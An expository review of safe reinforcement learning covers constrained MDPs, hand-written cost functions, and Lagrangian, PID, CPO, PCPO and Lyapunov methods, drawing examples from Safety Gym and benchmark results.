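# Learning what is forbidden from exploration or expert demonstrations in safe reinforcement learning, and the dependence on hand-written cost functions

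## What is a cost function, and what does safe exploration ask of an agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid doing certain things. For example, a robot should not injure the people it works beside, and a system that manages a power grid should not damage the grid.

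*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) gives the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over the television, even when the television stands on the best route to a clean floor. The state is the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving, which patches of floor are dirty and where the television stands. An action is something the robot can do next, such as turn left or drive forward. The dynamics determine how the state changes after the robot acts. They include what its body and controls can do, so a heavy robot at full speed needs some distance to brake, whatever action it chooses. The reward might be one point for each patch cleaned. The policy, which training changes, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

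One could protect the television by taking points off the reward whenever it falls. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which dates from 2019, give two reasons against this. Nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce which degree of safety: if it is too small the robot learns to drive through the television, and if it is too large the robot may learn nothing at all. And a fixed penalty, even one that yields a careful robot in the end, does nothing about the televisions it breaks while learning. Yang and colleagues add that large penalties can destabilise training and produce an agent that refuses to move. (A robot that never leaves its dock breaks no televisions.)

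Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) introduced *CRAX*, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods. One of the methods they included subtracts the safety cost from the reward. After training, its policies stayed within the safety limit on seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

### The constrained Markov decision process

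The usual alternative is to keep two accounts. Alongside the reward there is a cost function, which charges a number for each unsafe state or action, and a cost budget, which limits how much the agent may run up. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gave the formal model its name, now generally shortened to CMDP. The agent's problem in a CMDP is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d .$$

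Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward function, $c$ the cost function, and $d$ the budget. At step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. Steps run from 0 to $T$, the last step of an episode, which is one run of the task, such as cleaning the living room once. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all the episodes that could occur under the policy, which can differ because the starting state, the dynamics and the policy may all involve chance. The problem also includes three things that are not in the formula: the set of possible states $S$, the set of possible actions $A$, and the dynamics $P$, which give the probability of each next state for a given state and action. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The cost also depends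 only on the current state and action.

A CMDP may have several cost functions, each with its own budget. Tomilin and colleagues define the constraint to hold from every starting state, whereas *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) averages over possible starting states.

Discounting is an odd fit for safety because it gives later harm less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a television that falls at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one that falls at step 0, though the damage is the same. In their experiments, Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted total costs, averaged over 128 test episodes, and count a policy as safe if the total stays below 25.

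In the television example, let the cost $c$ be 1 at the step when the television falls and 0 at every other step, with no discount. Since the television can fall only once per episode, the expected total cost is the probability that it falls. A budget of 0.01 then permits an average of one broken television per hundred cleanings.

A budget on an agent's average cost per episode can be a hard or a soft constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the constraint hard if the budget equals the lowest cost any episode could have, which researchers normally take to be zero, and soft if the budget is larger. Because costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if practically every episode costs nothing. Under a soft constraint, the average can hide occasional episodes with very high costs. For example, a policy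 that costs nothing in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth meets a budget of 25, as does a policy that costs 25 every time.

Other formulations are available when that difference matters, and Wachi and colleagues collect seven. One limits the probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode. Another requires the total cost to stay within budget with probability 1, so low-cost episodes cannot offset one that goes over. The strictest formulations limit the cost at every step, and that limit may change over time.

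A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a forbidden room. The expected number of such steps is never smaller than the probability of entering the room, so a limit of 0.01 on expected cost guarantees at most a 1% chance of entry. But a 1% limit on the chance of entry doesn't guarantee an expected cost of at most 0.01. A robot that enters in one episode out of a hundred and then stays for fifty steps has an expected cost of 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable cost function can imply a limit on probability, but that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent. A limit on expected total cost is still the most common choice, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so existing algorithms can handle it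 with little change.

### Safety during training and safety afterwards

The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but it doesn't specify whether the agent must already follow one during training. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the agent within its constraint while it is still learning. This matters when an engineer trains the cleaning robot in a real living room and cares about every television that falls. In a simulator, the engineer may only need the finished policy to be careful.

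Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "safe" exploration. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the field as requiring constraints to hold in both training and deployment. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state the requirement most precisely in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. They require $J_c(\pi_n)\le d$ in every training episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy used in that episode and $J_c(\pi_n)$ is its expected total cost. They tolerate some loss of reward during learning, but aim to keep it small. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which is motivated by planetary exploration and healthcare, goes further and requires constraints to hold almost surely, meaning with probability 1, throughout training. Yang and colleagues require much less. They want the agent to satisfy its constraints "as much as possible" while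 it learns, and they explicitly leave zero violations to later work.

A method can finish training within its safety budget even if it exceeded that budget earlier. Tomilin and colleagues measured how far four methods overshot the budget during training. In one task, a simulated humanoid must run forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it along the way, and one of those overshot by more than the entire budget on average over the whole of training. The fourth never exceeded it but barely learned the task. In two navigation tasks, where the agent must circle a point or push a block, every method broke the constraint noticeably. Tomilin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. If that is right, an agent that starts with no knowledge of danger cannot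 explore with perfect safety, and any method meant to guarantee such safety must get that knowledge from a source other than the agent's own exploration.

Ray and colleagues therefore recommended three measurements: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost per step over all of training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the average cost per step treats a few long violations like many brief ones. They show two paths with similar total cost, one with eight consecutive steps in the forbidden zone and the other with at most three, and propose measuring the longest run of unsafe steps relative to the length of the path. This seems a clear improvement for hazards like overheating, but it adds nothing for the television, where one unsafe step is enough to do the damage. How bad a violation is depends on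 the hazard, and a count of steps reflects that only if the person who wrote the cost function included it.

### A rule in English and in mathematics

A hand-written cost function is one that a person specifies in mathematics, logic or code. Many are short. In the humanoid task, the cost at each step is $w\,\mathbf{1}[v_t>\tau]$, where $v_t$ is the speed, $\tau$ is the speed limit, $w$ is a weight, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In another task from Tomilin and colleagues, which imitates a low ceiling, the cost is $w\max(0,\,h_t-h_{\max})/\delta$, where $\delta$ is a scale. This cost is zero when the body's height $h_t$ is at or below the limit $h_{\max}$, and it rises linearly above the limit with slope $w/\delta$.

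Somebody had to choose each of those constants, and they do not carry over from one robot to another. Tomilin and colleagues set each robot's speed limit relative to the speed it reaches without any constraint. At the easiest level, the limit is 2.62 metres per second for a four-legged robot and 0.74 for a one-legged hopper.

Rules about the order of events take more work. Yang and colleagues give this example, in English and then in symbols:

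> Do not visit the lava before visiting the water.

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\,s_t\in\text{lava}\,]\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,\nexists\, s_{t'}\in\text{water},\; t'\in\{0,1,\dots,t-1\}\,]=0$$

The first bracket is 1 if the agent is on lava at step $t$, and the second is 1 if the agent was not in water at any earlier step $t'$. Their product is 1 only when both conditions hold, and the sum counts the steps in the episode where this happens. The equation requires the count to be zero, so it is a hard constraint with the sum as total cost and a budget of zero.

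To use the formula, someone must already have decided which states count as "lava" and which as "water". Those labels come with a grid world but not with a camera image of a living room. The second bracket also depends on earlier states, which the cost function of an ordinary CMDP cannot take into account. The usual fix is to record in the state whether the agent has touched water yet, but a person has to think of that too. It is also easy to write the formula incorrectly. Without the small stroke through the $\exists$, which turns "there is" into "there is no", the formula would forbid the lava only after a visit to the water, which is nearly the opposite of the rule in English.

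### Two sources of knowledge and two complaints

Yang and colleagues divide earlier work by how the agent learns what is forbidden. The agent may explore and receive a cost when it does something wrong, or it may study expert demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of someone or something doing the task safely.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes the standard setup for exploration. The agent starts without knowing the dynamics, the reward function or the cost function, and after each action it observes only the next state and the reward and cost of that step. It learns where the dangers are by recovering, step by step, a cost function that was formally defined before training began, and in the usual benchmark a person wrote that function.

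Yang and colleagues criticise both lines of work on two grounds. First, a person must still specify the constraint in mathematical or logical form, which takes expertise that most potential owners of a cleaning robot lack. Second, they argue that existing methods do not represent the constraint explicitly and separately from the reward-maximising policy, so the agent must be retrained from scratch for a new task even if the constraint is the same. They instead let people state the constraint in ordinary English.

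Ray and colleagues had addressed the complaint about mathematics two years earlier. They conceded that constrained reinforcement learning typically requires someone to specify cost functions as well as rewards, and that critics could fairly say the approach only moves the difficulty elsewhere. They answered that methods for learning rewards from human data could also learn cost functions.

They expected almost the reverse of what Yang and colleagues report about reuse. They reasoned that a reward for assembling one product is of little use for teaching an agent to assemble another, while a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the agent is building. They did not test this conjecture experimentally. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish the cost function from the policy. A policy that has learned to clean one room around one television may well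 be useless for another job, but the function that assigns a cost to a fallen television can be reused unchanged in the next CMDP. The complaint about reuse therefore applies most strongly to methods that produce only a policy.

In their complaint about exploration methods, Yang and colleagues cite five papers published or released between 2017 and 2020: constrained policy optimisation by Achiam and colleagues, reward constrained policy optimisation by Tessler and colleagues, a method by Chow and colleagues that uses Lyapunov functions (a tool from stability theory), Yang and colleagues' own projection method, and a method by Stooke and colleagues that borrows a controller from engineering. All five use the CMDP and take the cost function and budget as given, so the complaint about mathematics is plainly fair here. The practice continues in the formulas that Tomilin and colleagues wrote for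 their tasks in 2026.

The four papers they cite for demonstrations are a stranger collection. The oldest, from 2011, introduces DAgger, a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner reaches. It is not obvious where a hand-written cost function would enter into DAgger, since the learner trains on the expert's choice of action. Two papers from 2018, by Rajeswaran and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The last, again by Yang and colleagues, starts from a baseline policy that need not satisfy the constraint at hand.

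The list omits inverse constraint learning, which infers from demonstrations the constraint that an expert obeys. This approach already existed in 2021, since Liu and colleagues list a method by Park and colleagues from 2019 and one by Scobee and Sastry from 2020. It aims to produce the cost function that Yang and colleagues complain a person must write, and Liu and colleagues hold that constraints inferred this way can generalise across environments. Yang and colleagues' claim that "all these works" need a constraint in mathematical or logical form therefore refers to nine papers, two of them their own, and leaves out the research most likely to prove them wrong. Their complaints are best tested separately against each family of methods.

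## How does an agent learn by trial and error to stay within a cost budget?

The exploration methods that Yang and colleagues criticised in 2021 all start from a cost function and a budget supplied in advance. They differ in how they use the costs measured during training to improve the policy. The simplest and still most common approach penalises each unit of cost and keeps adjusting the penalty until the agent stays within its budget.

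### A price that adjusts itself

The price is the Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward, $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost and $d$ for the budget. The Lagrangian method replaces the constrained problem with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi)-d\bigr).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so the agent can simply train on $r-\lambda c$ at each step. The outer problem sets the price. When the cost is over budget, raising $\lambda$ makes the whole expression smaller, and when the cost is under budget, lowering it does. Training therefore repeats three steps:

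1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Compare the average cost per episode, $\hat J_c$, with the budget, and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_c-d)\bigr)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Update the policy so that it earns more of $r-\lambda c$.

Suppose the cleaning robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of the television, and its budget is 25. Over a batch of episodes, its average cost is 40. With a step size of 0.02, the multiplier rises by $0.02\times(40-25)=0.3$, say from 0.5 to 0.8. If a step near the television gains the robot 0.7 points on average, that step was worth taking when the penalty was 0.5, but the new penalty of 0.8 outweighs the gain.

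The multiplier stops changing only when the cost equals the budget, or when the multiplier has reached zero and the agent still stays under budget. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) showed how badly a guessed penalty can fail. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and gave it a cost for leaving a permitted strip. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

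In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) extended the method to constraints that are not discounted sums of costs, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. Many algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts future reward from each state, by updating each prediction using the prediction for the next state. A critic can learn a discounted sum this way, but not every quantity that an engineer may want to limit. RCPO therefore trains the critic and the policy on $r-\lambda c$, using the discounted sum of $c$ as a guiding penalty, and adjusts $\lambda$ by measuring the original constraint over whole episodes. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and $\lambda$ slowest of all. They proved that RCPO converges to a policy that satisfies the constraint, assuming that every local minimum of the guiding penalty also satisfies it.

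They compared RCPO with fixed penalties on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25%, a limit meant to make the motors last longer. Each cell below gives the torque, then the reward. Rewards are comparable only within a row.

| Robot | No penalty | Fixed penalty of 0.1 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
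| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

The middle column supports the case against fixed penalties, since the same coefficient left two robots over the limit, kept a third from earning any reward, and worked fairly well on the Ant. RCPO's results were also mixed, with three of its six policies finishing slightly over the 25% limit. On Walker2d, the robot trained without a penalty stayed under the limit and earned more than five times the reward of the one trained with RCPO. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge Walker2d as an exception.

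### Why the price overshoots, and how to damp it

The convergence proof for RCPO requires the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the agent may therefore go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. A faster multiplier causes other problems, and the usual problem at intermediate speeds is oscillation.

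This happens because the multiplier adds up all past excesses. The next table continues the cleaning robot example with invented costs, a budget of 25, a step size of 0.02 and a starting multiplier of 0.5.

| Update | Measured cost | Multiplier, plain rule | Multiplier with a proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.80 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 37 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 31 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
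| 5 | 18 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 17 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 33 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

Under the plain rule, the penalty peaks at update 4, when the cost returns to the budget of 25. No further correction is needed, but the high penalty keeps pushing the cost down to 14. The penalty falls for as long as the cost is under budget, so it is lowest at update 8, when the cost rises past 25 and the agent overshoots again.

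Engineers know this behaviour from thermostats and cruise control. They call a correction based on accumulated past error integral control, and the standard remedy adds a term for the present error (proportional) and one for its rate of change (derivative). The combination is PID control. Stooke and colleagues applied it to the multiplier. With $\Delta_k=\hat J_{c,k}-d$ for the excess at update $k$, their rule is

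$$I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+\Delta_k),\qquad \lambda_k=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\,\Delta_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\max(0,\hat J_{c,k}-\hat J_{c,k-1})\bigr).$$

Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the plain method, with $K_I$ as the step size. The last column of the table shows the price when a proportional term with $K_P=0.02$ is added and the costs are kept the same, although in a real run the different prices would change the costs too. The price now jumps as soon as the robot goes over budget, and it is already falling when the cost gets back to 25. The derivative term acts even earlier, raising the price if the cost rises from 18 to 23, while the robot is still within budget. The integral term is still needed because the proportional term is zero when the cost equals the budget, and the agent needs a positive price to stay there.

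There is a mathematical reason for the damping. Stooke and colleagues start from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr of the simpler problem of minimising a function $f(x)$ subject to $g(x)=0$. In continuous time, the plain multiplier method makes $x$ obey

$$\ddot{x}+A\,\dot{x}+\alpha\, g(x)\nabla g(x)=0,$$

which has the form of a spring with friction. The last term pulls $x$ towards the constraint, and the matrix $A$ determines the friction. Adding a proportional term of strength $\beta$ changes $A$ to $A+\beta\nabla g\nabla g^{\top}$. The extra matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can add friction but never remove it.

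Stooke and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots cross an open floor to reach goals or press buttons. The simulator places hazards at random in each episode and adds a cost when the robot touches one. The plain rule led to oscillation or slow overshoot in most of the environments. In one hard task, where a four-legged robot with twelve joints must press buttons, adding a proportional term removed the oscillation at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 and kept the reward high. A large enough step size could also remove it, but then the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robot received less reward. Across four environments, proportional control reduced the total violation over training for a wide range of step sizes.

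Some benchmarks would have missed this improvement. Eckel and colleagues note that many comparisons measure only the reward and cost of the final policy.

### Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian method can be expected to produce a safe policy only once training has converged. Achiam and colleagues designed CPO to keep every policy during training at least nearly safe, by checking the predicted cost of each update before making it.

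The check relies on an exact formula for how the expected cost changes when a policy $\pi'$ replaces the current policy $\pi$:

$$J_c(\pi')-J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\bigl[A_c^{\pi}(s,a)\bigr].$$

The cost advantage $A_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the extra future cost the agent should expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The symbol $d^{\pi'}$ stands for the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with later visits discounted. Sampling those states requires running the new policy, but the aim was to check the policy before running it.

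CPO therefore uses the states that the old policy visited. The result is a surrogate, an approximation that it can compute from data already in hand, and it is accurate as long as the two policies behave similarly. To keep them similar, CPO allows only policies within a trust region around the current one. Let $\pi_k$ be the current policy, and let $G_c(\pi)$ be the average cost advantage of the actions that a candidate policy $\pi$ would take in the states that $\pi_k$ visited. $G_r(\pi)$ is the same average for reward. Each update solves

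$$\max_{\pi}\; G_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_c(\pi)\le(1-\gamma)\bigl(d-J_c(\pi_k)\bigr),\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta .$$

The first constraint keeps the surrogate cost, $J_c(\pi_k)+G_c(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$, within the budget. In the second, $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the old policy's.

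A neural network has too many parameters for an exact solution, so CPO simplifies once more. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $g$ and $b$ the gradients of the reward and cost surrogates, $c=J_c(\pi_k)-d$ the current excess, and $H$ a matrix that describes how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. The problem becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}(\theta-\theta_k)\le 0,\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^{\top}H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\delta .$$

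The linearised cost constraint is a flat boundary with the permitted policies on one side, and the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy. CPO moves as far as it can in the direction of higher reward while satisfying both constraints. It computes new multipliers from scratch at every update, so multipliers from earlier updates can't cause overshoot. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraints. If the ellipsoid doesn't reach the permitted side, CPO ignores reward for that update and moves in the direction that reduces cost fastest.

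Achiam and colleagues also proved how bad an update can be in the worst case. If the update solves the surrogate problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\;\le\; d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. It is instructive to put in the values from their own experiments, $\gamma=0.995$ and $\delta=0.01$. The permitted excess is then about 5,600 times $\epsilon_c$. At this discount, a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to only 200. With a budget of 10 and costs of at most 1 per step, the bound excludes nothing unless $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.034. Shrinking the trust region helps slowly, since a bound ten times tighter needs a $\delta$ a hundred times smaller. The theorem explains why small steps are safer, but it would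 not reassure the owner of a television.

The case for CPO therefore rests on the experiments. Besides the circle task, Achiam and colleagues used a task in which the agent gets reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it collects. They trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, and compared CPO with a Lagrangian baseline that used the same trust region. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task and kept it there. The baseline usually finished within the limit but exceeded it during training. In the circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the baseline approximately satisfied the constraint until it learned to run, at around update 350, when its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point mass safe but greatly reduced its reward.

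In all but one of these tasks, the algorithms constrained the real cost plus a learned prediction of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state soon. CPO nearly met the constraint even without this added term. The prediction network resembles later safety critics.

### Projection and Lyapunov functions

CPO has trouble when the policy is already over budget, as a randomly initialised one may well be. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which splits the update in two. PCPO first takes the best step for reward within the trust region, ignoring cost. It then projects the result onto the constraint set, moving to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within budget.

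For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, both at 0. Reward rises with the first parameter, and cost rises equally with either (its gradient is $(1,1)$). The agent is 0.1 under budget, and the trust region is a circle of radius 0.2. PCPO first steps to $(0.2,\,0)$, which is 0.1 over budget, and then moves to the nearest permitted point, $(0.15,\,-0.05)$. CPO moves directly to the best permitted point in the circle, roughly $(0.18,\,-0.08)$, and gains slightly more reward than PCPO.

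If the agent is instead 0.5 over budget, the nearest permitted point is 0.35 away, outside the circle, so CPO falls back on its recovery step. PCPO moves to the boundary of the permitted region in one step, landing at $(-0.15,\,-0.35)$. But that point is almost 0.4 from the start, well outside the region where a linear estimate is reliable. Accordingly, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO for a policy within budget, but the bound loosens as a policy goes further over budget.

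Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on two tasks from the CPO paper and two traffic-management tasks with fairness constraints. They report that PCPO had, on average, more than 3.5 times less constraint violation and about 15% more reward than earlier methods.

Chow and colleagues took a different route in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019). In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases as a system runs, and engineers use it to prove that the system stays stable. Here the function $L$ gives each state an allowance for future cost. The starting state's allowance must be no larger than the budget, and in every state the policy must satisfy

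$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[L(s')]\bigr]\le L(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Suppose the robot is in a state with an allowance of 10 and there is no discount. It may take an action that costs 2 and leads to a state with an allowance of 7, because $2+7$ is less than 10. It may not always choose one that costs 2 and leads to an allowance of 9. Applying the inequality again and again along an episode shows that the expected total cost cannot exceed the allowance at the start. A budget for the whole episode has become a limit that the algorithm can check in each state.

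To construct $L$, the method needs a policy that already meets the budget. It can then enforce the limit through a safety layer, a final stage of the policy network that adjusts each proposed action. The method aims to keep the policy safe both during training and at the end. Stooke and colleagues judged that its gains over Lagrangian methods were mixed and that it was harder to implement and tune.

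### The simple method holds its own

By 2019, CPO and the Lyapunov method both had better guarantees than the plain Lagrangian approach. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to compare such algorithms. According to Packt Hub, it has 18 environments and nine more for debugging. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better in the comparison. Joshua Achiam co-wrote the CPO paper, the Safety Gym comparison and the PID paper, so bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the result.

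Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute CPO's extra cost in practice to the error from approximating a nonlinear problem with a linear one. Safety Gym also moves its hazards in every episode, which probably makes the cost estimates noisier than in the circle task, which has a fixed boundary. Their own method first calculates the best safe distribution of actions near the current policy, then trains the network to imitate it. They report up to 1,000 times better sample efficiency than methods that can learn only from fresh data.

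*Saute RL* (2022) reports a later comparison on a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. The costs are from training episodes.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Cost at the 90th percentile | Cost at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
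| Lagrangian on the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the plain Lagrangian method gave practically indistinguishable results, and both were close to training with no constraint. PID control lowered the mean cost a little, but its worst episodes had the highest costs in the table. Across their tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between PID and plain Lagrangian training, even after considerable tuning. This doesn't refute Stooke and colleagues, who measured excess cost over a whole run and worked mostly with robots that were harder to control, but PID control seems to do little beyond fixing oscillation.

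The last two rows differ from the others because their methods don't constrain average cost. One constrains the high-cost tail of the distribution. The other, Sauté, adds the remaining budget to the state, so the policy can choose safer actions as the budget runs out.

### Results from 2026

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) keeps the Lagrange multiplier but applies it to the cost above the budget in each episode, so a low-cost episode cannot offset a high-cost one. The agent tracks its accumulated costs as part of the state and learns the whole distribution of outcomes as well as the mean.

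They tested it on Safety Gymnasium, a more recent benchmark by Ji and colleagues. In its first-level car task with a budget of 25, the best earlier returns they could find were 29.08 for a method that learns a model of the dynamics and 22.09 for one that does not. The second method ends the episode when the agent breaks the constraint. They report that their agent matched or beat the baselines on all six speed-limit tasks and beat them by a large margin on all sixteen navigation tasks. A version with an ordinary constraint on average cost had a mean just under the budget, as intended, but single episodes often exceeded the budget, sometimes by more than double.

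*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) also tries to reduce the oscillation. It describes how the multiplier falls once the policy is safe, so that optimizing for reward makes the policy unsafe again. During training, the method samples actions close to the agent's own choice, uses a learned cost estimate to pick one with a lower predicted violation, and nudges the policy towards it.

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) instead adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy is over budget. The correction is proportional to the excess and inversely proportional to the squared steepness of the constraint, so the agent takes smaller steps where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost. This is similar to the proportional term in the 2020 PID method, but its strength adapts. Both papers report a faster or steadier return to safety than standard Lagrangian methods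 on simulated robots. Overshoot is evidently still common enough for researchers to work on, six years after PID control and nearly forty after Platt and Barr.

### Where the constraint comes from and where it ends up

In all these methods, the simulator gives the agent the cost of each step together with the reward. In the circle task, for example, the cost function is $\mathbf{1}[\,|x|>x_{\lim}]$, where $x$ is the robot's position across the strip and $x_{\lim}$ is 2.5 or 3 depending on the robot. There is no wall at the edge, so the robot can learn that it has crossed the limit only from the cost.

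Liu, Cen and colleagues regard learning from "constraint violation signals" alone as the more general setting, because it needs no expert and no prior knowledge of the dynamics. That is fair, but the signals still need a source. Some of the training runs by Stooke and colleagues lasted 40 million steps, and every step needed a cost. A person could not label that many steps by hand, so in practice a formula computes the costs. CPO's prediction network also depends on this formula, because it learns to predict entry into states that the formula has already marked as unsafe.

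Training mixes what the agent learns about the constraint with what it learns about the task. Each update changes the policy's parameters to improve some combination of reward and cost, and RCPO trains a single critic on the two combined. What the finished network has learned about the strip can't be extracted from the rest. Stooke and colleagues train a separate critic for cost, but it predicts the cost of following the current policy, so its predictions no longer apply when a new reward leads to a new policy.

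The multiplier cannot transfer to a new task either. Stooke and colleagues point out that if all rewards become ten times larger, the best policy stays the same but the correct multiplier also becomes ten times larger. The agent of Moghimi and Ávila Pires is a partial exception to these limits, since its user can change the budget without retraining it, as long as the reward stays the same.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot wants it to water the plants. The owner can keep the cost function but not the policy, so the robot has to train again. The multiplier starts at zero, as it did by default in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues and of Stooke and colleagues. Until it has risen far enough, the robot has little reason to go round the television.

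## Why are cost functions hard to write, and can human labels replace them?

A Lagrange multiplier can find the right penalty for each unit of cost, but a person still has to decide what counts as a cost. Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks by Ray and colleagues, is useful for examining those decisions because its hazards are simple and the researchers documented their choices. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it, and kept most of the original hazards.

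### Which events count, and how much

Robots in Safety Gym have five kinds of things to avoid. Hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can drive through but should not enter. Vases are small, fragile blocks that it should not touch or move, and pillars are fixed obstacles. Gremlins move around, so the robot has to stay out of their path. In tasks where the robot must press a particular button, it should not press the others. Whoever sets up a task decides how many of each kind to include and, separately, whether each kind counts toward the cost function.

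In the easier version of the task where a robot drives from goal to goal, one vase stands among the hazards, and the cost function does not penalize hitting it. The easier box-pushing task has a pillar that the robot can also hit without penalty. The documentation for Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task keeps this arrangement, with eight hazards that count and one vase that does not. The robot has sixteen sensor readings reserved for vases, so it can detect the vase, hit it in every episode and still finish with no recorded safety violations. The vase's exemption is deliberate, but the cost function would be the same if its author had forgotten about vases.

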